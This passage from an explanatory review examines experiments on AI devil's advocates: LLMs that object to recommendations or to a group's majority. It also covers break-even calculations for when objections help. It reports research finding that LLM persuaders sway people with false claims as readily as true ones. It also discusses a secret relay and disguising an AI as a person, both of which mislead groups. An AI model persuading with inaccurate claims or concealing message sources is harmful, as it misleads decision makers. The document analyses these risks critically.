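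Neither of Nemeth's experiments measured whether people made better decisions. Someone who lists balanced thoughts may still make an unfair award, and a group with many ideas may still choose a bad one. Participants also reacted to scripted messages, whereas a real advocate can reply when someone defends the plan and keep arguing. The results therefore don't contradict the strategy experiments, which compared devil's advocacy with consensus or expert advice and rated what the groups produced.

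Real discussions have shown a similar gap between assigned and authentic dissent in how people look for information. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind were assigned to use devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement prevented this more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was part of the explanation, since a group that is sure of its answer has little reason to look for evidence against it.

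An organisation can use both kinds of dissent together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing course of action when their members really disagreed and they also used a devil's advocate. The role may help people who already have doubts more than it helps a unanimous group, although unanimous groups seem to need it most.

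### Effects on satisfaction

Structured conflict can improve decisions without pleasing the people who make them. In the 1986 experiment, members of groups that used it were less satisfied than members of consensus groups. The middle managers in the 1989 study re-examined their assumptions more when they used either form of conflict, but they accepted their group's decision less. Lower acceptance matters if the same managers have to carry out the decision. It may also be reasonable, since someone who has heard the objections to a plan should probably be less enthusiastic about it.

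Chanin and Simko instead found higher satisfaction under both forms of conflict than under consensus, although in their abstract they claim this only for dialectical inquiry. They thought participants had found the structured debate exhilarating. They studied few groups, so the lower satisfaction in Schweiger's research is better supported, but people may well enjoy an argument more in a game. The managers' reactions also improved with practice, so some of the initial dislike may wear off.

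### An advocate with nothing to lose

A program can play devil's advocate, either against a recommendation or against a group's majority. Everyone then knows that the dissent is assigned, and in Nemeth's experiments that was enough to remove its benefit. But a program can object at every meeting without anyone having to risk offending colleagues or losing a promotion.

An AI devil's advocate objects because it was instructed to. That shouldn't matter much if a good reason is enough to make people reconsider, but its objections will be easy to dismiss if people reconsider mainly because someone they respect has taken a risk to disagree. Which of these is true for objections from a machine?

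## AI devil's advocates that argue against a recommendation

An AI devil's advocate is usually a second program, typically an LLM, that works alongside the system making the recommendation. It receives the case and a position to oppose, and writes objections for the user to consider before deciding. In the liver case, the objections might prompt the radiologist to ask whether the small cysts could be a scanner artefact, or why a patient with echinococcosis would have such a high fever.

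The designer must decide what the advocate opposes, what it knows about the case, when it speaks and whether it answers replies. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, built four versions of an advocate with GPT-3.5-turbo, an early LLM. Each version read a description of a criminal defendant and then questioned a prediction about whether he would reoffend. Two opposed an AI model's prediction, and two opposed the view most of the group held at first.

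For each target, one version was interactive and the other was not. The non-interactive advocates posted three objections of fewer than 20 words each at the start of the discussion, then stayed silent. The interactive ones went through up to three steps whenever a participant sent a message:

1. The LLM decides whether the message analyses the case, asks a question or does neither. It replies only to analysis.
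2. It decides whether the participant is siding with the position it has to oppose. If not, it stays silent.
3. It reads the whole discussion so far and writes one or two sentences challenging the participant's reasoning.

An interactive advocate that opposes the AI's recommendation never challenges anyone who argues against it. If the recommendation is right and one member of the group wrongly doubts it, the advocate in effect supports the mistaken doubt.

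The LLM had the AI model's prediction but no information about how the researchers had trained the model, so it could argue against the prediction without being able to identify where the model was likely to be wrong.

### Groups predicting reoffending

Chiang and colleagues recruited 350 people online to work in 120 groups of three, although some groups lost a member. Each group judged eight real defendants. Participants read eight facts about each one, such as his age, race, previous crimes and current charge, and predicted on their own whether he would reoffend within two years. They then saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat window and made a final prediction. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

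The researchers gave RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult crimes from its training data. In the experiment, it was correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others, for an overall accuracy of about 56% on the cases an average group saw.

| The advocate opposes | Interactive | Groups | Clearest effect compared with no advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
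| The AI's prediction | Yes | 28 | More accurate decisions (p = 0.047) |
| The AI's prediction | No | 28 | Followed right predictions more often (p = 0.062) |
| The group's majority | Yes | 17 | None |
| The group's majority | No | 23 | None |
| No advocate | – | 24 | – |

Only the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, and only barely. The researchers compared four advocates with the control group on three measures, without correcting for the number of comparisons. With 12 independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one would look significant almost half the time.

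The improvement was also small. Chiang and colleagues report a gain of 0.135 standard deviations, which for a right-or-wrong answer is at most about 7 percentage points, or about one extra right decision for every two groups.

None of the advocates significantly reduced over-reliance. Over-reliance seemed lower with the interactive advocates than with the non-interactive ones (p = 0.063), but the reported averages differ by only about a seventh of a standard deviation, and a difference that small would normally give a much higher p-value in a sample of this size.

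Accuracy improved mainly in ordinary cases rather than for the defendants in RiskComp's blind spot, where a good objection would have been most useful. One group did receive a relevant question from its advocate, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" But the group couldn't have answered it, because the model had made one mistake about a Black defendant and one about a white defendant in the practice cases, which suggested that it treated them alike. Chiang and colleagues think the advocate might do better if it were given information about the model's training data.

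Oddly, objecting to the AI may have made groups follow its correct predictions more often. If the effect is real, weak objections may have reassured people that the prediction was sound. This would resemble Nemeth's finding that people who faced a human devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original view.

Opposing the majority made no significant difference. Opposing the AI did better than opposing the majority, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.064). Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were too weak to move a majority, or that people became less willing to talk when the advocate challenged their own views. Also, when the majority agrees with the AI, an advocate opposing either one argues against the same position, which makes any difference between the two approaches harder to detect.

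### How the groups felt about it

The advocates did not significantly change how much mental demand, time pressure, effort or frustration people reported. But people with the interactive advocate that opposed the AI felt the least successful, rating their performance at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for those with the non-interactive version. They also found their teammates' information less useful than the control group did (3.82 against 4.41). These groups still made the most accurate decisions, and they wrote about 200 more words than the control groups. Perhaps arguing about a prediction's weaknesses makes people less sure of it, even when they are right.

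Participants rated the interactive advocates significantly higher for quality and for the sense of working together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly.

In the chat logs, the devil's advocate had some of the weaknesses of an early LLM. It repeated itself until people ignored it, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". It asked about facts that were not in the defendant's profile. Its three steps took time, so its replies sometimes arrived after the conversation had moved on. In another group, the advocate urged people to look beyond a defendant's criminal record, and an irritated participant pointed out that the defendant had 19 previous crimes.

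That irritation may have affected the results. The software removed people who were inactive for more than two minutes, and the researchers did not find out why others left. If the advocates drove away impatient participants, those who remained may have been more careful than the people in the control groups.

### Objecting when the AI is usually right

RiskComp was right only a little more than half the time, which favours a devil's advocate. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also tested a devil's advocate with a more accurate AI. Shuai Ma led both this study and the one on graduate admissions.

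The researchers asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People could do this with about 80% accuracy on their own. Some participants had an AI that was right about 18 of the items (90%), and others had one that was right about 13 (65%). The researchers told everyone how accurate their AI was. After giving a first answer, each participant received help in one of three forms:

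- The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyser highlighted the words for and against all three categories and marked the two likeliest. This is close to evaluative AI.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's answer, and marked another category to consider. It did this even when the AI agreed with the participant.

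The highlights came from LIME, a standard method for estimating which words influenced a model's prediction. No LLM wrote any arguments. The more accurate AI used BERT, a much earlier kind of language model, and the less accurate one used a simple statistical model.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender better than analyser and advocate | Analyser better than advocate |
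| Over-reliance | Advocate lower than analyser | Analyser and advocate lower than recommender |
| Under-reliance | Recommender lower than analyser and advocate | Advocate highest |

These differences were significant, except that the paper's text gives no p-value for the last one. The advocate did not produce the best accuracy with either AI. It seems to have made people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones, and few wanted to keep using it.

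Ma and colleagues say that the advocate "consistently reduces overreliance", but the evidence is weaker with the more accurate AI. With that AI, the reduction was significant compared with the analyser but not with the recommender, and each participant saw only two wrong predictions.

An advocate that always objects also hides whether the AI disagrees with the participant. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, their errors are unrelated, and wrong answers divide evenly between the two wrong categories. They agree on 73% of the items, and when they do, the participant is right 99% of the time. When they disagree, she is right only 30% of the time, so knowing whether the AI agreed would help her a lot. If the advocate objects in both cases, she can't tell them apart, and her accuracy stays at 80% unless she learns something from the few words it highlights.

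### One adviser who disagrees

An adviser who reaches a different answer independently gives the user more information than one who always objects. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied independent advisers in an experiment with 348 people. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone had a high income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave their own answer to each question before seeing advice from one, three or five AIs.

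The advisers were decision trees, and each was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o put their reasons into words but did not choose their answers. People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% right versus 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% versus 64%), but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

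With three advisers, either all agreed or one dissented. The table shows what people did when they initially disagreed with the majority of the advisers.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right majority, advisers unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to a right majority, one dissenter | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, advisers unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
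| Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, one dissenter | 60% | 75% | 65% |

With a single dissenter, people conformed much less on all three tasks. They were far more likely to keep a right answer but also far less likely to correct a wrong one.

These rates allow a version of the break-even test. For income, dissent raised the share of right answers by 39 percentage points when the majority was wrong and lowered it by 44 points when the majority was right. Dissent therefore helps only if the majority is right in less than 39 ÷ (39 + 44) = 47% of these disagreements. The thresholds for reoffending and dating are 59% and 60%. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that, when one adviser dissented, the majority was right in slightly more than 60% of the disagreements. If so, the dissent probably lowered accuracy somewhat on income and made little difference on the other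 two tasks.

This calculation assumes that dissent caused the change in behaviour. But the advisers split when their models disagreed, not at random, and the majority was generally less reliable in those cases. People may have been more cautious partly because the cases looked harder.

Tsuchiya and Baba also report that when one of three advisers dissented, people's final answers were more accurate than their first answers on all three tasks. This shows that advice from a divided panel was better than no advice, but not that the dissent itself helped.

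One dissenter among five advisers had less consistent effects. In the reoffending task, the share of people who switched to the majority's answer when it was right fell from 68% to 35%, but how often people kept their own right answer did not change significantly. When the advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and people became less confident. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly affect accuracy or reliance.

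### When an advocate should object

Neither study of devil's advocates reports the rates needed for the break-even test. Chiang and colleagues report reliance in standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues show it only in charts. But the test still shows how to decide when an advocate should argue against a recommendation.

If an objection cuts over-reliance by *d* points and raises under-reliance by *e*, it prevents more errors than it causes when *q*, the probability that the AI is right in that particular case, is low enough:

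*q* < *d* ÷ (*d* + *e*)

With the first section's figures of *d* = 20 and *e* = 5, the advocate should object when the AI is less than 80% likely to be right. This threshold is above 50% because, by assumption, the advocate's objections work better against wrong answers than right ones.

The table applies this to 100 invented cases, 80 of which the AI gets right. The AI is confident about 60 cases and uncertain about 40.

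| | AI right | AI wrong | Errors an objection prevents | Errors it causes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 54 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.7 | +1.5 |
| AI uncertain | 26 | 14 | 2.8 | 1.3 | −1.5 |
| All cases | 80 | 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

An advocate that objects every time interrupts the user 100 times here with no benefit, while one that objects only when the AI is uncertain interrupts 40 times and prevents 1.5 errors.

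An objection from the selective advocate is also evidence that the AI is wrong. The advocate objects in 14 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong and 26 of the 80 where it is right, so an objection has a weight of evidence of ln(0.70/0.325) = +0.77. The user should therefore raise her estimate that the AI is wrong from 20% to 35% before she reads the objection. But the system could convey the same information by displaying that the AI is "65% likely" to be right, and in the fishing experiment a stated probability worked about as well as evidence. The content of the objection has to add something more to justify the time it takes to read.

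A serious weakness of selective objection is that the advocate doesn't object to the AI's six confident mistakes. Users may come to treat the lack of an objection as approval. If that raised over-reliance on those six cases by 25 percentage points, it would cancel the whole gain, unless it also led people to follow more of the 54 right answers. A model may also be confident about cases unlike any in its training data. RiskComp was least accurate about kinds of defendants missing from its training data, and an advocate that relied on RiskComp's confidence might not have objected in those cases.

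To avoid this, the advocate could object when a second, independently trained model disagrees with the first. Its objection would then reflect a real difference between models, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels. This could catch some mistakes the first model makes confidently, but not those that both models make.

The advocate should object more often when the stakes are higher. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises from 80% to 60 ÷ 65 = 92%. The advocate should then object even in the confident cases, where the AI is right 90% of the time. Ma and colleagues likewise suggest using a devil's advocate for high-risk decisions even when the AI is accurate. They also propose, but did not test, a system that changes roles according to its confidence. When unsure, it might analyse the options without recommending one.

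### Talking people out of right answers

The main worry about a persuasive devil's advocate is that it will lead people to reject correct recommendations. If it is designed to oppose every recommendation, it has to make the best case it can against the correct ones too.

Recent LLMs are very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people chatted with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much stronger than GPT-3.5. In conversations about UK policy, the AIs moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to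 34% after talking to a human.

Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's minds more. Worryingly, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people felt it had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

These results also suggest that an AI's arguments can persuade people without a show of conviction. The AIs used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and emphatic language did not explain why the AIs were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. But participants in the Hackenburg team's experiments didn't know that their partner might have been assigned its position, whereas users of a devil's advocate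 do.

If an advocate is equally persuasive whether the recommendation is right or wrong, *d* equals *e*, and the advocate does harm whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the advocate raises under-reliance and cuts over-reliance by 20 points each. The advocate then adds 16 errors per 100 decisions and prevents 4. An advocate twice as persuasive would do twice the harm. An advocate's value therefore depends on how much more persuasive it is when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. Increasing its persuasiveness in both cases by the same proportion only magnifies the effect it already has.

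One reply to this worry is that Hackenburg and colleagues measured political attitudes and charitable donations, which have no right answers. A radiologist can check an objection against the scan, and she knows more about scans than most people know about policy. This is a good reply if checking is easy, but if the advocate makes a dozen claims and she has a hundred scans to read, she may not check any of them.

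Designers can also limit how much the advocate says. When the researchers restricted the AIs to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds, the AIs were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. This removed the AIs' advantage over experts, but they were still persuasive, since the coached debaters moved people by almost 10 points compared with a neutral conversation. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading helps little in medicine, where the doctor may act on her decision the same day.

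A more promising reply is that LLMs may argue better for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' beliefs and then had the models debate subjective questions. Its results support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If this carried over to factual decisions, an advocate would be weaker when it opposed an answer it believed to be right, so *d* would be larger than *e*. But it would argue just as sincerely against a right answer that it believed to be wrong, and experiments on subjective questions can't show how often that would happen.

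LLMs also sometimes abandon a position they have been told to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had LLMs try to persuade people of assigned answers, and for one experiment it dropped the six questions on which the model had conceded most often. Conceding would be useful in a devil's advocate if it happened mainly when the recommendation was right, but an LLM that gave in to any confident user would be no help.

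Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI devil's advocates lead people to reject correct recommendations. Chiang and colleagues found no significant drop in how often groups followed correct predictions. In Ma's news task, however, the advocate only highlighted words and still led to more under-reliance than the recommender, so people can lose confidence in a correct answer without hearing a persuasive case against it.

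### What stronger models may change

A current LLM would probably avoid many of the faults that annoyed Chiang's participants. It should repeat itself less, invent fewer facts and follow a group discussion more easily. But it could also write a much better case against a correct recommendation. No experiment described here has tested a strong LLM as a devil's advocate on decisions with known answers.

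The recommendations will improve too, which makes the break-even test harder for a devil's advocate to pass. A better advocate could still fail if the recommender improved faster.

If an LLM could reliably tell which recommendations were wrong, it would be simpler to have it correct them. An advocate makes more sense when it has information the recommender lacks. RiskComp used only eight facts about each defendant, whereas an LLM could read the whole case file and object that RiskComp had left out a relevant fact. The group could then check that fact themselves, however persuasive the LLM was.

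## AI devil's advocates that argue against a group's majority

Sometimes only one member of a group knows the fact that would change its decision, and that fact isn't in any file. Suppose the hospital committee from the earlier example is about to buy its new scanner, and the three senior members are in favour. The fourth, a junior radiographer, used the same model at her last hospital and knows it often shows cysts that aren't there. But the seniors will soon decide whether to renew her contract, so she tells them the scanner sounds fine.

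An AI devil's advocate could help her by making its own objections, so that she is no longer the only one with doubts. It might ask whether anyone has used this scanner before. Or she could tell it privately about the false cysts, and it could raise the problem for her.

Not every majority needs a challenge. Suppose each senior is right about 70% of yes-or-no decisions. If they made up their minds independently and all three agree, the probability that they are right is

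0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%

If all three trusted the same sales presentation, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 70%. With the previous section's figures, an objection does more good than harm when the position it opposes is less than 80% likely to be right. An advocate should therefore challenge the second group but not the first. The two groups may look the same in a meeting unless someone asks the seniors what they base their views on.

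### Two ways for the AI to dissent

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, describe a system for group chats that can support a junior member in either way. (Soohwan Lee's team is not the one led by Le that ran the house-price experiment.) The system uses GPT-4o and divides the work into steps:

1. After about eight messages from the group, a summary agent describes the prevailing view in a few sentences, along with people's reasons for it.
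2. A conversation agent writes a counterargument. It starts by agreeing with something, then gently offers another opinion or asks a question.
3. A checker looks for repetition. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar two lists **a** and **b** are as (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|). A result close to 1 means that the messages say nearly the same thing.

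An interval of eight messages gives each of four people time to speak twice. But because the interval is fixed, the AI also objects when the group is already arguing. The summary agent's instructions also define a consensus as any position that at least two of the four people share. If one senior sided with the radiographer, the AI might treat their view as the consensus and argue against it.

In counterargument mode, the AI makes only its own objections. In relay mode, the junior can also send it private messages, which it rewords and posts as its own opinions. When it has no message to pass on, it writes counterarguments, so the seniors can't tell which objections are the junior's. If it only relayed messages, each post would reveal that someone disagreed, and in a group with one junior, the seniors could easily guess who.

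An earlier draft of the team's main paper, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, illustrates the relay. A junior privately writes that one candidate would suit a government-run company better than a private one. The AI tells the group that steady candidates often seem safe, but that the best fit can depend on the company and the role. This protects the junior by removing most of what she said. The more specific a person's knowledge is, the harder it is to pass on without identifying them. If the AI treated the radiographer's warning the same way, the committee might hear only that image quality matters. If it mentioned the false cysts, the seniors might wonder how it knew and remember where she used to work.

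### What the experiments tested

Lee and colleagues first tested counterargument mode in 2025, with 48 people in 12 groups. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 people in 24 groups, with 12 groups using each mode. Both papers give identical psychological safety scores for counterargument mode, including the standard deviations, so the second paper appears to include the first one's groups rather than being an independent replication.

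The researchers randomly assigned Korean adults to be seniors or juniors, with three seniors and one junior in each group. The chat labelled every message "Senior" or "Junior". The researchers promised each senior a gift card worth 20,000 won and each junior one worth 15,000, and let the seniors decide whether the junior had contributed enough to earn the other 5,000. In the end, everyone received 20,000.

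Each group had two 20-minute discussions, one with AI and one without. One task was to choose an employee to promote to team leader, and the other was to choose a contractor. Each task offered a safe option, a riskier one with more potential, and a rather unattractive compromise. The instructions told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice. This created the intended disagreement, with seniors rating the safe options highest and juniors the risky ones. The researchers did not check whether juniors felt less powerful.

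In these tasks, unlike in the scanner example, the juniors disagreed because they had different goals, and they had no decisive fact to share. The tasks also had no right answer, so the experiments could not measure decision quality. Participants only rated how satisfied they were with the decision and how valid they thought it was. About 80% of the decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

The table shows the juniors' average answers in the 2026 paper, on scales from 1 to 7, and how much they typed.

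| | No AI | Counterarguments | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the decision | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

In the paper's statistical model, the relay made juniors' ratings significantly worse on all five questions. Counterarguments made juniors feel significantly less marginalised and more satisfied with the process and the decision. Seniors' ratings changed much less. Only 12 juniors used each mode, and each rating comes from a single question, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

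The first column also combines two groups of juniors who started from different levels. According to the 2025 paper, juniors in the counterargument groups rated their comfort at 3.67 without AI. If these are the same people, the relay juniors would have averaged about 4.83 without AI. Comfort therefore rose from 3.67 to 4.08 with counterarguments (not a significant change) and fell from 4.83 to 3.17 with the relay. One would expect some movement towards the average by chance, but the relay juniors ended up below where either group had started.

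The abstract of the 2026 paper claims that the relay increased minority participation, but the evidence for this is weak. Juniors typed 23% more than without AI, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the number of messages they sent hardly changed. Some of the extra text may also have been in private messages to the AI rather than to the group.

The higher satisfaction with counterarguments is encouraging, but it would also be a concern if the AI made juniors happier with decisions that seniors still controlled. One junior thought the group might as well decide without the AI if the outcome was going to be the same.

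### Why the relay backfired

The main reason seems to be that seniors ignored the AI. One told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This doesn't hurt the junior when the AI came up with the objection, but when she wrote it, she sees the group dismiss her idea and can't defend it as her own without giving up her anonymity.

The junior also could not get credit for a good point she relayed through the AI, because the seniors would have thought it was the AI's. They decided her bonus partly by judging her contribution, so juniors in this experiment had a financial reason to speak for themselves. In real organisations, people build a reputation by making good points that others remember.

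Juniors had practical complaints too. They might have to wait for eight messages before the AI spoke, and the discussion could have moved on by then. One found it hard to study the task, form an opinion and decide what to tell the AI all at once. Another said the AI had made her idea sound too formal. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people preview and edit the AI's wording and choose when to post it. This could fix the timing and the tone, but it wouldn't make seniors pay attention or give the junior credit.

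Offering someone a secret channel may also make her feel less safe, because it suggests that disagreeing openly is dangerous. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the relay introduced all these differences at once.

Perhaps juniors would welcome the relay more if they had more to lose. The juniors risked a few dollars among strangers who didn't know their names, whereas the radiographer could lose her job. She might accept feeling ignored in exchange for protection. Lee and colleagues think a relay could be worthwhile in organisations that punish dissent severely. But it would protect juniors there only if seniors couldn't guess which messages came from them, which the study did not test.

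### Whether groups find the best candidate

Researchers can tell whether an AI improves a group's decisions only if the task has a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a hidden profile, like the one in the pilot-selection experiment. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, rated "average", "good" or "exceptional". The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings.

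Everyone could see four of the attributes. The researchers divided the other six among the members, two each. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person could see before the discussion.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

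Each member's information favoured a different candidate, and A was the best. Suppose member 1 tells the others that A is exceptional at mentorship and teaching. Member 3 now counts four exceptional ratings for A and three for C, which is enough to change her mind. Member 2 counts three each for A and B, so she also needs to hear from member 3 that A is exceptional at collaborations.

A third of the groups had no AI, a third had a shared AI facilitator that posted to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private one. After each new message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest rating was above 70, it wrote that kind of message. The rating for devil's advocacy rose when people agreed quickly and nobody objected. When GPT-5 played devil's advocate, it named the group's favourite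 candidate, chose a rival and argued for that rival.

| | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members voted for A | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private attributes of A that the group discussed | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Both kinds of facilitator significantly increased the share of groups that succeeded (p = 0.022 for each). This result is much better evidence of improved decisions than a satisfaction rating. Córdova and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by Alsobay and others, LLM facilitation made groups share more information but did not reliably make them more accurate.

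However, the study can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the researchers did not test it separately. Nearly everyone saw a summary, while 56% of people with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one saw an objection. Most of the benefit may well have come from the summaries, because they counted the exceptional ratings that people had mentioned for each candidate, which is how one finds the answer in this task. The advocate did not know who the best candidate was, so it could also have argued against A once the group had correctly settled on her.

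The AI also had help that it wouldn't have in a real meeting. The shared facilitator's instructions listed the attributes on which each member had private information, though the AI did not know the candidates' ratings. An AI in the hospital committee wouldn't know that the radiographer had used the scanner.

A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last member to join a correct majority. In 25 of the 52 successful groups with AI, at most one member had enough information by the end to see that A was best. The others must have trusted a teammate or guessed. Trusting a teammate worked well here, but people in the hospital committee would probably trust the senior members.

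The experiment also differs from the scanner decision because its members had equal status and started with three different favourites, so no one had to stand up to a majority. Córdova and colleagues suggest that future studies could give most members the same wrong favourite, which would be a harder test.

### Does a secret relay mislead the group?

Lee's team told participants that the system's messages came from the AI. In relay mode this was only partly true, and only the junior participant knew. The obvious objection is that people are entitled to know when a message comes from a colleague.

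Secrecy can also make decisions worse. A colleague's sincere dissent is itself evidence, unlike an objection the AI was told to raise. If the radiographer speaks through the AI, the seniors will mistake her dissent for an assigned objection and give it too little weight. They also can't ask her how often the false cysts appeared or whether a software update fixed them.

Members could also abuse the relay by using it to make false claims without having to answer for them. Lee and colleagues warn that people in the majority could exploit it too, for example to make their view seem more widely shared. It is also unclear who is responsible for a relayed argument. One participant asked whether he or the AI would be to blame if the AI's words changed the decision.

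The best defence of secrecy is that the radiographer might otherwise say nothing. The committee would then be misled anyway, because it would believe that she supports the purchase. A vague warning that seems to come from an AI gives the seniors at least some chance to investigate.

The committee could avoid both secrecy and silence by agreeing in advance that the AI may pass on members' views without saying which messages are relayed. The seniors would then know that an objection might come from someone with first-hand experience. Lee and colleagues point out that in practice everyone usually knows what a system can do. But seniors who know about the relay will be more likely to suspect that an objection came from the junior.

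A safer version might collect information before the meeting, as Lee and colleagues also suggest. The AI could ask all four members what they know about the scanner and share the answers with everyone as a list without names. Asking for facts rather than opinions would make it less obvious who opposes the purchase, and nobody would mistake a member's knowledge for the AI's. The radiographer's answer could still identify her if the seniors remember her last job.

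People seem to value this kind of openness. In the study by Córdova and colleagues, participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private ones on seven of eight questions, although both worked equally well. Some participants with private facilitators disliked that the AI told each member something different. On balance, the objection holds against the secret relay Lee's team tested, but not against one the whole group has agreed to use.

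### Is a machine's dissent easier to dismiss?

Seniors admitted to ignoring the AI devil's advocate, and one explained that he gave its words less weight because it wasn't a person. In the 2025 interviews, a senior said that the AI had prompted useful thoughts at first, but that he ignored it more as the discussion went on. Seniors also noticed that its position shifted with the group's, which made it seem to disagree just for the sake of disagreeing. These reactions are consistent with the weak results of Chiang's majority-opposing advocates and of the human devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments.

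However, the juniors were human, and although they argued for their own views in both discussions, the groups still usually chose what the seniors wanted. Lee and colleagues did not include a condition with a second human dissenter, so their results can't show whether the seniors would have taken a person's objections more seriously than the AI's.

Another reply is that the AI can help without persuading the seniors if it makes speaking easier for the junior. Lee and colleagues cite classic research in which visible dissent reduced the pressure to conform, and one junior was relieved that "It wasn't just me that had a different opinion". Juniors felt less marginalised when the AI made counterarguments, but they did not feel significantly safer or write more.

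A group could also make objections harder to ignore by having each member write a short reply, or update a rating of the options, before the vote, as Lee and colleagues suggest. This would force the seniors to respond, but the step could become a formality, and the researchers have not tested the idea. Several participants said they might have paid more attention if they had thought a person wrote the AI's messages. Disguising the AI as a person might therefore make its objections more effective, but it would mislead the group even more than the secret relay does.

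An AI's objection can influence a group that doesn't respect the AI if it prompts a member to share what she knows. Suppose the AI asks whether anyone has used a particular scanner, and a junior radiographer describes her experience with it. Her senior colleagues then have to respond to a first-hand report, which is harder to dismiss than an objection from a chatbot. But she may still stay silent if those colleagues decide on her contract.
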